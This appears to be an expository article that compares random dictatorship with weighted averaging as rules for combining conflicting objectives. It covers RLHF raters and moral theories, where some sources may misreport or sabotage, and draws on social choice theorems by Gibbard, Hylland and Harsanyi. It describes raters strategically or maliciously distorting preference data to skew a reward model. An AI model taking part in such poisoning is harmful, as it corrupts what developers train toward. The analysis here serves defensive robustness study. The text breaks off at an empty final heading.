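# Random dictatorship versus utilitarian averaging when some value sources may be adversarial

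## The two rules and the kinds of adversary

Random dictatorship and weighted averaging are two rules for turning conflicting objectives into one decision. Both belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences. Random dictatorship picks one member of the group at random and lets that member decide. Under weighted averaging, every member scores every possible outcome, and the outcome with the highest weighted average is chosen. Voting theorists studied such rules long before anyone applied them to AI. The choice between them now matters to people who build AI systems, because these systems often have to act on the wishes of many people who disagree, some of whom may be lying about what they want.

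Companies usually tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the company fits a reward model to those marks. The reward model is a program that gives any answer a numerical score, and the company adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the raters really disagree, fitting the reward model determines how much each rater's preferences count, as well as estimating the right answer.

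Now suppose that some raters have noticed this. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of raters who systematically misreport their preferences so that the model will favour their own narrative. Suppose also that one rater has no narrative to promote and wants the chatbot to be useless. The company could pool all the marks into one average, or it could keep a separate reward model for each rater or group of raters and draw one at random to decide. Halpern and colleagues list this random draw among the uses for a collection of reward models. The question is which method leaves the honest raters better off when the company does not know who they are.

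### Sources, options and rules

A source is anything that supplies a candidate objective, such as a person, a group, a moral theory, or a learned reward model. Combining people's views (social aggregation) and combining moral theories (moral aggregation) are usually treated as separate subjects. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that a developer who does only social aggregation moves the problem of moral aggregation somewhere harder to see. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the same terms work for both.

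An option is one of the actions, policies or models among which the rule has to choose, and the menu is the full set on offer. Every source i carries a weight wᵢ, its fixed share of the influence, and the weights add up to 1. Every source also reports a score uᵢ(x) for each option x, with higher numbers for better options. Weighted averaging takes the option with the largest value of

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

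Random dictatorship draws source i with probability wᵢ and takes the option that source i scores highest. An option's chance of winning is therefore the total weight of the sources that put it first. A lottery is any assignment of probabilities to the options that adds up to 1, but "the lottery" below means random dictatorship. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), describes a simple version in which everyone's ballot goes into a hat, one is drawn, and the option it ranks first is chosen. Gibbard gave it as an example of an unattractive rule.

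The designer has to fix the probability of drawing each source before any reports come in. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make this a condition of their result that sources do best by reporting honestly under the lottery, since a source that could raise its own chances through its report would have a reason to distort it. Whether the designer draws once or separately for each query matters less. In their model, where each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, both versions give everyone the same expected welfare.

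The lottery uses only the top option of the source it draws, so it treats a source that barely prefers P to C the same as one that loathes C. Averaging uses every number the sources report, so it can reflect that difference, but it also gives a dishonest source many more numbers to falsify.

### Why the scores need a common scale

Adding up scores from different sources makes sense only if the scores are in the same unit, and on the standard theory of utility they are not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory uses numbers to represent how a person ranks gambles, and multiplying all the numbers by 10 or adding 3 to each leaves that ranking unchanged. So, as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, these numbers alone give no meaning to the claim that getting coffee rather than tea matters twice as much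 to Alice as getting beer rather than vodka matters to Bob. Moral theories raise the same difficulty. Under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, it is wrong to halve that average in order to quadruple the population. Under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, it is wrong not to. Neither theory determines which of these wrongs is greater.

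One way out is to rescale each source so that its worst option on the menu scores 0 and its best scores 1:

new score of x = (uᵢ(x) − lowest uᵢ) / (highest uᵢ − lowest uᵢ).

A rescaled score has a definite meaning. If a source gives C a score of 0.8, it is indifferent between having C for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of its best option and a 20% chance of its worst. (A source that scores everything equally would make the formula divide by zero, but such a source has no influence on the choice anyway.)

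Capped averaging is weighted averaging in which every reported score must lie between 0 and 1. Without the cap, a dishonest source with a tenth of the weight could decide the outcome alone by giving its favourite option a score of a million. The cap prevents that source from raising or lowering any option's average by more than 0.1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) lists this protection against inflated scores among the standard reasons for putting scores on a common scale, along with giving everyone an equal say. Capping differs from rescaling because a source could obey the cap and still use only part of the range, such as 0.5 to 0.6. The two are equivalent when every source uses the full range.

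The 0-to-1 scale is still a convention. The economist Amartya Sen, whom MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord quote, observed that other systems look just as fair, such as giving the worst option 0 and making each person's scores sum to 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalise the variance of each source's scores. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, count utilities as comparable when they can all be measured in a common unit, and show that averaging on the 0-to-1 scale is one choice of unit among several. Different units can lead to different collective decisions.

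Another problem is that the rescaled scores depend on which options are on the menu. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that adding or removing an option that everyone likes less than some other option can change the scores of all the rest. According to MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, rescaling for each menu can even produce cycles, where A beats B on one menu, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third.

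The lottery can run without a common scale because it never adds scores together, but comparing its performance with that of averaging requires one. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) compare rules this way in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, where they call the lottery "random-favorite" and averaging on the 0-to-1 scale "range voting". They concede that the scaling is "arguably ad hoc", but argue that an instruction to score candidates from 0 to 1 means nothing until someone says what 0 and 1 stand for, and that worst and best are the most natural choices.

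### An example with ten sources

Ten sources of equal weight choose among four options, P, Q, C and Z. In the chatbot case, P might be a model that answers bluntly, Q one that hedges a great deal, C a compromise between them, and Z a model that gives useless answers. Nine of the sources are honest, and the tenth is trying to get Z chosen.

| | P | C | Q | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest sources | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
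| Four honest sources | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| One malicious source | – | – | – | wants this |
| Honest welfare | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Honest welfare, in the bottom row, is the average of the honest sources' true scores for an option. For P it is (5 × 1 + 4 × 0.1) / 9 = 0.6, and for Q it is (5 × 0.1 + 4 × 1) / 9 = 0.5. All nine honest sources give C 0.8, so its average is also 0.8. Honest welfare excludes the malicious source's satisfaction, however much that source would enjoy Z.

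If the malicious source does not take part and the nine honest sources share the weight equally, averaging picks C, with honest welfare of 0.80. The lottery picks P with probability 5/9 and Q with probability 4/9, so its expected honest welfare is 5/9 × 0.6 + 4/9 × 0.5, or about 0.556. C never wins the lottery because no source ranks it first. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) gives this as the reason random dictatorships are often undesirable, saying that they "cannot compromise".

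The lottery still passes a standard test of efficiency. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) defines a rule as ex post efficient if it never puts positive probability on an option when every source prefers the same alternative. The lottery passes because any option it selects is some source's favourite. Averaging also passes, at least when reports are honest, because an option that every source prefers must have a higher average.

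But ex post efficiency depends only on the result after the draw. Before the draw, the lottery gives each of the five P-supporters an expected score of 5/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 0.1 = 0.6, and each of the four Q-supporters 0.5. C would give all nine a certain 0.8, so they would all prefer it to the lottery, but this does not affect whether the lottery is ex post efficient.

In this example the lottery yields 0.556 / 0.80, or about 69%, of the best achievable welfare. Because one example proves little about a rule in general, researchers look for the worst case over every possible set of scores. They report the welfare ratio, which is the rule's expected welfare in that case divided by the best achievable. Some papers report the inverse and call it distortion.

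### Honest, strategic, malicious and unresponsive sources

An honest source reports its true scores. A strategic source has ordinary aims and misreports its scores when doing so serves those aims. A malicious source reports whatever most harms the honest sources. Some sources don't respond to incentives, such as a moral theory or a frozen reward model (one its developers have stopped training).

Strategyproofness concerns strategic sources. A rule is strategyproof if no source can get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other sources report. When chance is involved, a source prefers the result with the higher expected score under its own true scores.

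The example shows how averaging fails this test. Among the nine honest sources, C's scores add up to 7.2 and P's to 5.4. Suppose that two of the five P-supporters turn strategic and report 0 for C instead of 0.8. C's total drops to 5.6, still just ahead of P's. A third P-supporter can now change the outcome. If it reports honestly, C wins, which it values at 0.8. If it also reports 0 for C, C's total falls to 4.8 and P wins, which it values at 1. The cap does not prevent these false reports, because they all lie between 0 and 1. Under the lottery, the same source would have no reason to lie, because its report matters only if it is drawn, and then it gets its favourite by naming P. Gibbard's theorem is that with three or more options, no other kind of rule based on rankings is both strategyproof and ex post efficient.

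Rescaling the scores does not protect averaging from sources that lie. Stuart Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that any way of normalising scores is vulnerable to lying if it always leads to efficient outcomes and does not make one source a dictator. Raters may well learn to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule.

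Strategyproofness has no benefit when sources do not react to incentives. For example, an AI system might weigh several ethical theories by its credence in each, meaning its degree of belief that the theory is the right one to apply. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines this kind of set-up. The scores utilitarianism assigns will not change strategically to beat those of Kantian ethics, but the theories' scores still have to be put on a common scale, which is a problem. A frozen reward model is less straightforward, because the people who supplied its training data did have incentives. If they were saboteurs, the model will keep giving the scores they trained it to give. It cannot adapt to the rule as a live saboteur would, so treating it as malicious gives an upper limit on the damage.

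When sources may be malicious, we need to measure how much welfare the honest sources lose. Strategyproofness only guarantees that a source can't gain by lying, and a malicious source may not need to lie. Under the lottery, it can truthfully name Z, and Z is chosen if that source is drawn. A rule could therefore be strategyproof and still leave the honest sources much worse off.

Researchers in neighbouring fields separate the two problems for similar reasons. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their strategic raters from earlier work in which an adversary tampers with a fixed fraction of the data. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025), a machine learning paper, explains that models of malicious noise allow corrupted examples to be as bad as possible but assume that they are few, while in strategic settings anyone may misreport, though only when they have something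 to gain. Defences against malicious noise rely on the large clean majority, so they may fail where everyone is strategic, although the paper adapts one family of them.

Distributed computing, the study of networks of machines some of which may be faulty or hostile, has a separate measure for malice. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Byzantine Game Theory*, describe the "Price of Malice", which measures how much worse a system of self-interested agents performs once malicious ones join it. Their own puzzle shows that choosing at random can limit such damage without making anyone honest. An adversary who knows the player's strategy has emptied one of four boxes labelled 8, 7, 5 and 4. A player who commits to one box can end up with nothing. A player who picks among the first three at random, with probabilities 35/131, 40/131 and 56/131, gets at least about 4.27 on average, whichever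 box is empty.

For these two rules, the corresponding quantity is the fall in honest welfare as a function of ε, the share of total weight (under averaging) or drawing probability (under the lottery) that malicious sources hold. In the ten-source example, ε is 0.1, and losses are measured from the honest welfare achieved with only the nine honest sources, which is 0.80 under averaging and 0.556 under the lottery.

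## The case for drawing one source at random

The argument for the lottery begins with what a source can achieve by changing its report. Suppose the designer has fixed source i's probability at wᵢ. If source i names option x, its expected score is

wᵢuᵢ(x) + (the part that comes from draws of other sources).

The part in brackets does not depend on x, because the rule ignores source i's report whenever it draws another source. So source i does best by naming its true favourite, which maximises uᵢ(x). It needs no information about the other sources to do this.

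Exaggerating scores fails for the same reason. In the ten-source example, three P-supporters could defeat the compromise C under capped averaging by scoring it 0 instead of 0.8. The lottery doesn't use their scores for C, so lowering them would have no effect. Scoring P at a million would have no effect either.

### The limit on malicious sources

The same reasoning limits what a malicious source can do. Let H be the expected honest welfare when the draw picks an honest source, and let h be the average honest welfare of whatever the malicious sources name. If malicious sources hold a share ε of the drawing probability, expected honest welfare is

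(1 − ε)H + εh.

The loss compared with H is therefore ε(H − h). Since H is at most 1 and h is at least 0, the loss is at most ε. In the ten-source example, H is 0.556, h is 0 and ε is 0.1, so honest welfare falls from 0.556 to 0.5 when the malicious source names Z, and no other choice by that source would lower it further.

This guarantee holds even if the malicious sources know every other report, coordinate with each other and submit last. It also holds for any number of options and any pattern of disagreement among the honest sources. Another version, that malicious sources decide the outcome with probability ε, doesn't require a common scale for measuring welfare.

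The bound assumes that honest sources keep reporting honestly. Strategyproofness supports this assumption, because a P-supporter that suspects sabotage cannot gain by changing its report to compensate.

The bound still applies only to the average. Whenever the draw picks the malicious source, the honest sources get Z and lose everything. The baseline is also the lottery's own 0.556, well below the 0.80 that C would give the honest sources.

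### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard showed in 1977 that few other rules might share these advantages without the lottery's inability to compromise. His theorem covers rules that take a ranking without ties from each voter and use the rankings to give each option a probability. The rule must be strategyproof whatever scores lie behind a voter's true ranking.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this type is a probability mixture of unilateral rules and duple rules. Under a unilateral rule, only one voter's ballot can affect the result. A duple rule fixes two options before anyone votes, and only those two can win. A majority vote between two options chosen at random is therefore a mixture of duple rules. Dictatorship is a unilateral rule, and so is a coin flip between one voter's top two options, an example from Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen.

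The proof starts from small changes to a ballot. Suppose a voter who ranks P, C, Q, Z swaps C and Q. Under a strategyproof rule, this swap cannot change P's probability. If it did, one of the two ballots would give P a better chance, and a voter who cared about almost nothing except P would submit that ballot regardless of how they really ranked C and Q. The swap cannot change Z's probability either, because a voter who cared only about avoiding Z would submit whichever ballot made Z less likely. So swapping two neighbouring options can only move probability between those two, and it must never lower the probability of the option that moves up. Gibbard shows that these two conditions together are equivalent to strategyproofness.

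Gibbard next proves that the amount of probability the swap moves is a sum of two parts. One depends only on the voter's own ranking, and the other only on how all the voters order C against Q. A series of swaps can turn any set of ballots into any other, so adding up the parts rebuilds the whole rule. Roughly, the parts that depend on one voter's ranking add up to unilateral rules, and the parts that depend on a single pair add up to duple rules.

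Random dictatorship follows from this result if the rule must also be ex post efficient and there are at least three options. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. Efficiency excludes a duple rule confined to C and Q, because it would pick one of them even if every voter preferred P. Efficiency also prevents a unilateral rule that depends only on Alice's ranking from picking C when she prefers P. If everyone else also preferred P to C, C's probability would have to be zero, and the other voters' rankings don't affect that probability. The rule can therefore only pick Alice's favourite, and a mixture of such rules is a random dictatorship.

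The argument depends heavily on requiring efficiency, as a variant by the economist Richard Zeckhauser shows. Gibbard quotes it from a 1973 paper. Each voter puts several ballots in the hat for their first choice, fewer for their second, fewer again for their third, and so on. If each of the nine honest sources puts in two ballots for its favourite and one for its second choice, P wins with probability 10/27, Q with 8/27 and C with 9/27, and expected honest welfare is about 0.64 instead of 0.556. Voters still gain nothing by lying, but if all nine sources ranked P first and C second, C would win a third of the time.

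Allowing a little inefficiency still leaves strategyproof rules close to random dictatorship. In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) consider strategyproof rules that give an option at most probability β when every voter prefers the same other option to it. With m options, any such rule must be a mixture in which random dictatorship has a weight of at least 1 − mβ. With four options and a β of 5%, that weight is at least 80%.

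Gibbard's second corollary replaces ex post efficiency with ex ante efficiency, which requires that no other lottery would be better for everyone before the draw. This stronger requirement gives a worse result, because the only strategyproof rule that meets it is outright dictatorship, in which the same voter decides every time. The proof uses a conflict like the one in the ten-source example. One voter is drawn with probability α and all the others share a different favourite, so the lottery gives that voter an expected score of α and each of the others 1 − α. Everyone would prefer a compromise that scores slightly above those figures to the lottery. Zeckhauser had already reached a related impossibility result, which Gibbard describes as stronger in one respect because it does not assume that ballots are rankings.

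### From rankings to scores

A rule that uses scores might do better, because it could take into account that all nine honest sources give C 0.8. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) motivates the search for such a rule with an extreme case. A thousand voters each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which random dictatorship never picks.

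The economist Aanund Hylland had already shown in an unpublished 1980 paper that letting the rule use scores does not help. Suppose there are at least three options, each source scores its best option 1 and its worst 0, and each has a single favourite. Suppose also that the rule is unanimous, meaning that an option wins for certain when every source likes it best. Hylland proved that, under these conditions, the strategyproof rules are exactly the random dictatorships. Unanimity is a much weaker requirement than ex post efficiency, so it is hard to object to.

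Gibbard's swapping argument can't prove this because, with scores, a small change in one number could in principle shift the probability of every option at once. Dutta and colleagues offered a newer and simpler proof. They start with two sources and raise one source's score for the other's favourite until it is almost 1, then use strategyproofness to show that the probability must be divided in fixed shares. They extend the result to larger groups by merging two sources into one.

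That proof has a gap. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008), in an erratum with the same title, report that John Hegeman found a step where they had exchanged two limits without justification. They repaired half of the step. For the other half they needed an extra assumption, such as that an option every source ranks last never wins, and they could not show that the assumption was unnecessary. Hylland's theorem does not depend on this repair, because Hylland's own proof uses a different argument. *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences* (Nandeibam, 2013) also uses a different argument, which first shows that each coalition of sources has a fixed amount of power and that these amounts are additive.

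The theorem does not cover rules that are not unanimous. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe a full account of the strategyproof rules that use scores as "still an open problem", and they point to published cases where such a rule gives everyone a better result than any rule based on rankings. The theorem can also fail when there is a limit to how finely sources distinguish between options. Dutta and colleagues construct a unanimous, strategyproof rule for two sources and three options that sometimes picks the compromise. If a source's scores for any two options are either equal or at least η apart, the compromise can win with probability up to η/(1 + η). This limit is about 9% when η is 0.1, and it approaches zero as η does. Other restrictions on what sources may want, such as preferences that are linear in a few features, leave more room for rules other than random dictatorship.

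### When sources are indifferent

The results so far assume that each source has one favourite. That is reasonable for a reward model that outputs long decimals, but less so for a moral theory that only sorts actions into permitted and forbidden. If the draw picks a source with several favourites, the method needs a way to choose among them.

The standard answer is random serial dictatorship. The rule puts the sources in a random order, the first source narrows the menu to its favourites, the second narrows what is left, and so on. This remains strategyproof and ex post efficient, but it can waste welfare in a way that random dictatorship with strict rankings does not. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give this example with four sources and four options:

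| Source | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and c tied, then b, then d |
| 2 | b and d tied, then a, then c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

Random serial dictatorship picks a and b with probability 5/12 each, and c and d with probability 1/12 each. A fair coin flip between a and b would be better for all four sources, for any scores consistent with their rankings. Source 1, for instance, has a one-half chance of getting one of its favourites under both methods, but the coin flip never picks d.

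Brandl and colleagues prove that a better tie-breaking rule cannot solve this problem. With at least four sources and four options, no extension of random dictatorship can treat all sources alike, treat all options alike, avoid this sort of waste and also be strategyproof. The result holds even for a weak form of strategyproofness that rules out only lies that would benefit the lying source whatever its exact scores.

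Ties also weaken the protection against malicious sources. In the table, c wins only when source 1 comes first and source 4 comes second, so source 1's indifference lets source 4 get an option that sources 2 and 3 both rank last. A malicious source could exploit ties in the same way and influence the outcome more often than its share ε. A designer who cares most about the bound could choose at random among the drawn source's favourites and ignore the other sources. However, this would sometimes select an option when another was just as good for the drawn source and better for all the others.

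### Proportional influence and moral uncertainty

So far the case has been about lying and sabotage. The lottery has other attractions that would remain if every source were honest.

One advantage of the lottery is that influence is proportional to weight. If we remove C from the ten-source menu and leave out the malicious source, averaging picks P over Q every time, so the four Q-supporters never get their way. Under the lottery they get it four times in nine. Proportionality also limits the damage if hostile sources gain a majority. With 51% of the weight, they can decide every outcome under capped averaging by scoring their choice 1 and everything else 0, but under the lottery they decide only 51% of outcomes.

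The lottery also does not require a common scale for the sources' utilities, so the sources have no reason to argue about normalisation, although they may still argue about the weights.

Both points also apply to an agent unsure which moral theory is right. *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes following each theory with probability equal to one's credence in it. In its example, someone has 68.58% credence in total utilitarianism, 30.42% in average utilitarianism, and 1% in Kantian ethics. They lay these end to end from 0 to 100, smallest first, and generate a random number in that range. If the number is 31, they act as an average utilitarian until they change their credences or reach the next scheduled draw.

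Moral theories don't lie, so strategyproofness doesn't help here, and the post relies on other advantages. The method is quick and doesn't require comparing value between theories. It also limits fanaticism, in which a theory one barely believes determines the decision because it assigns enormous scores. Under the lottery, a theory with 1% credence has a 1% chance of being drawn. Splitting a theory into several versions makes no difference, since their credences add up to the same total. This is an advantage over following the theory one finds most likely, because a split can leave a rival as the most likely, but weighted averaging has the same advantage.

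The post's author was not convinced by the model and expected some form of averaging to do better. The main worry was that the lottery ignores stakes. One commenter imagines someone split evenly between average and total utilitarianism who is considering an action worth +5 on the first theory and −100 on the second. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both, yet the lottery recommends the action half the time. Another commenter replies that sensitivity to stakes is not obviously a virtue, and compares it to letting the pushiest friend in a group always choose the restaurant.

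The reply has some force, because the example only works if +5 and −100 are in the same unit, and a person drawn to the lottery may well deny that they are. But a weaker form of the objection still holds. According to a single theory, this decision might matter much less than most of the others the theory bears on, and the lottery ignores that difference too, even though it involves no comparison between theories.

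A further objection in the comments is that repeated draws can be self-defeating. Someone has hidden $10 in one of two envelopes, and you are 55% confident that it is in the first. You pay $1 to take an envelope and then get 100 chances to switch, at $1 each. If you redraw your view each time, you will switch a little under half the time and spend about $50 trying to win $10. Even picking the less likely envelope and keeping it would be better.

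The obvious remedy is to draw one source and use it for every decision. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, drawing once gave the same expected welfare as drawing afresh for each query, but the two can differ when decisions affect one another, as in the envelope example. Drawing once is also risky when some sources are malicious, because one unlucky draw puts a malicious source in control of every decision.

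### Does the lottery leave too much to chance?

Gibbard complained in 1973 that drawing a ballot leaves too much to chance, and his 1977 theorem did not change his opinion. He took the theorem as bad news about strategyproofness, because he considered any mixture of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions".

Defenders can answer that the chance is unavoidable. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a rule that limits the role of chance and respects unanimity is either manipulable or dictatorial. A fixed dictator would not remove the risk of picking a saboteur, because a designer who can't tell which sources are malicious might appoint one permanently.

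This answer works only for someone who insists on full strategyproofness. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) explains why someone might not insist on it. Every fully strategyproof rule based on rankings can choose an option that all but one of the voters put last, as happens when the lottery picks Z. Lederer proposes a variant that selects an option outright if all but k voters name it, and draws a voter at random otherwise. With ten sources and k = 1, a single saboteur could not change the outcome if the nine honest sources agreed on a favourite.

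The variant is strategyproof only for voters who strongly prefer their favourite. The gap between their first and second choices must be at least k times the gap between their second choice and their worst. The P-supporters in the ten-source example don't meet this condition, because their gaps are 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose that eight sources name C and the malicious one names Z. A P-supporter who truthfully names P gets an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.74. If it names C instead, nine out of ten agree, C wins outright, and the P-supporter gets 0.8. This lie also benefits the other honest sources, so losing strategyproofness is not always harmful.

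Lederer also shows a limit to such repairs. When voters may be nearly indifferent between their top two options, no ex post efficient rule that is strategyproof for them can guarantee an option a probability much higher than its share of first choices. If 60% of voters rank an option first, for example, the rule can guarantee it a probability of little more than 60%.

The complaint about chance is strongest when the stakes are high. A 10% chance that a saboteur sets the goals of a powerful AI system is much worse than a 10% chance of a useless chatbot answer, but the bound of ε is the same for both because the worst available option always scores 0. Spreading control over many small draws helps if the harms are separate and reversible, because a saboteur with a tenth of the probability then gets its way in about a tenth of the decisions. If a single bad choice is irreversible, more draws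 increase the risk. With ε at 0.1, the chance that at least one of ten independent draws picks the saboteur is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

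## The case for maximising a weighted average

In the ten-source example, all nine honest sources prefer the compromise C to the draw between P and Q. Defenders of averaging think a good rule should never override a preference that everyone shares, even a preference between gambles. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi proved that this requirement, with a few further assumptions, implies weighted averaging.

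### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem relates the sources' rankings to an overall ranking, which stands for what is best all things considered. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with these premises:

- Each source ranks gambles by their expected score, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.
- The overall ranking also orders gambles by an expected score.
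- If every source finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall. If some source also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better overall. (This is the Pareto condition.)

It follows that the overall score of an option is a weighted sum of the sources' scores.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. In its example, Ann and Bob each get a piece of fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. An apple scores *a* for Ann, and a strawberry scores *s* for Bob. *V* is the overall score, set at 0 when both get coconuts.

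Now compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so the two flips are equally good overall, and therefore

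V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry).

When only Ann's fruit varies, the overall ranking must agree with Ann's, so the first term on the right is a times some fixed weight. In the same way, the second term is s times another fixed weight, so the overall score is a weighted sum of a and s.

This proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob, which is not true of a menu like P, Q, C and Z. Other proofs avoid the assumption, but they use harder algebra, and more than one set of weights may fit.

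The lottery breaks the Pareto condition whenever everyone prefers a compromise to the draw. Under the theorem, there is also no positive reason to draw lots, because a gamble's overall score is an average over its possible outcomes and so can never be higher than the score of the best one. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that when two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, but Harsanyi's premises count the coin toss as no better. Someone who values the lottery for its fairness will probably reject the second premise for this reason.

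### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that weights exist but does not determine their values. Harsanyi's 1955 version did not guarantee positive weights, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, because its Pareto condition covered only cases where everyone is indifferent. Equal weights need a further premise of impartiality, which makes sense only if we can already compare how well off different people are.

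Another dispute is about what the sum measures. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern scores describe attitudes to gambles, and that nobody had shown that they measure wellbeing. Suppose a person's score is the square root of their wellbeing. Two people with 5 units each then have a higher total score than one with 10 and one with 0, although total wellbeing is the same. Adding up these scores favours the worse off, so it isn't utilitarianism. Greaves replies that "wellbeing" did not refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, and that Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise in this way. The dispute matters less to a designer choosing a rule, because averaging still follows from the premises whatever we call the quantity averaged.

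The argument has a more serious gap when some sources may be hostile. Its premises concern what sources truly prefer, so they don't show that adding up *reports* is wise. Most designers would also reject the Pareto condition if it counted a saboteur's wishes. If we apply the theorem to the honest sources alone, it supports ranking options by a weighted sum of those sources' true scores, and honest welfare is one such sum. A designer who can't tell which sources are honest can't calculate it, and averaging everyone's reports is an attempt to approximate it.

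### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Philosophers have reached the same formula by asking what someone should do when unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option according to a theory. They recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness when theories' scores are comparable. This is weighted averaging with credences as the weights. The main argument for it is that we already treat other kinds of uncertainty this way, and moral uncertainty doesn't seem different enough to need its own rule. Even if moral truths are necessary, we can still assign probabilities to moral theories, as we can to mathematical claims, whose truth is also necessary. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins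 a dollar if the digit is 7.

In *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, Riedener (2020) gives a more formal argument. It uses a theorem like Harsanyi's, but with theories about the value of outcomes in place of people. If the theories and the overall ranking all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the overall ranking also satisfies a Pareto condition, then the overall ranking maximises an expected value across the theories.

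*Moral Uncertainty* uses the example of Susan to argue for a rule that can compromise. Susan has to decide how to use a medicine, and is evenly split over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters.

| | Chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare matters (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Permissible | Extremely wrong |
| B | Slightly wrong | Slightly wrong |
| C | Extremely wrong | Permissible |

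MacAskill and colleagues think Susan should choose B, even though she is certain that B is at least slightly wrong. A rule that always picks some theory's favourite option, as the lottery does, can never choose B.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe two theories that score three options (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). Averaging picks the middle option as long as neither theory has more than 70% of the credence. Random dictatorship gives each theory an expected score equal to its credence, so these are also the cases in which both theories do at least as well with the middle option. If one theory has 80% of the credence, averaging picks the option it scores highest, and the other theory gets 0.

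Averaging also responds to how much is at stake. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Kira has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates count as well, 10% that all animals do, and 20% in an absolute ban on eating pork. If only human welfare matters, the pie is the best choice, but only because Kira would enjoy it a little more. The other views consider ordering it seriously wrong. Random dictatorship would still choose the pie 40% of the time. Newberry and Ord think averaging would plausibly choose the curry, because it is the only dish that none of the views considers seriously wrong.

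Some theories only rank options. For these, MacAskill and colleagues suggest the Borda rule, which awards points by position and averages them, weighted by credence. For example, a judge must choose whether to convict an innocent defendant, order a retrial or acquit, while a crowd outside threatens to riot. The judge has 35% credence in a theory that ranks these convict, retrial, acquit, 34% in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 31% in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. With two points for first place and one for second, the retrial averages 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. The Borda rule therefore picks the retrial, while random dictatorship would convict 35% of the time.

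However, averaging does not always produce what people would call a compromise. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose between health proposals affecting three equal groups. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two of the groups and $1 for the third, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. Averaging favours the first proposal, while multiplying the groups' gains favours the second. When the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposals that multiplication favoured. The methods disagreed in only about 17% of the scenarios with randomly generated gains.

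### The source that reports a billion

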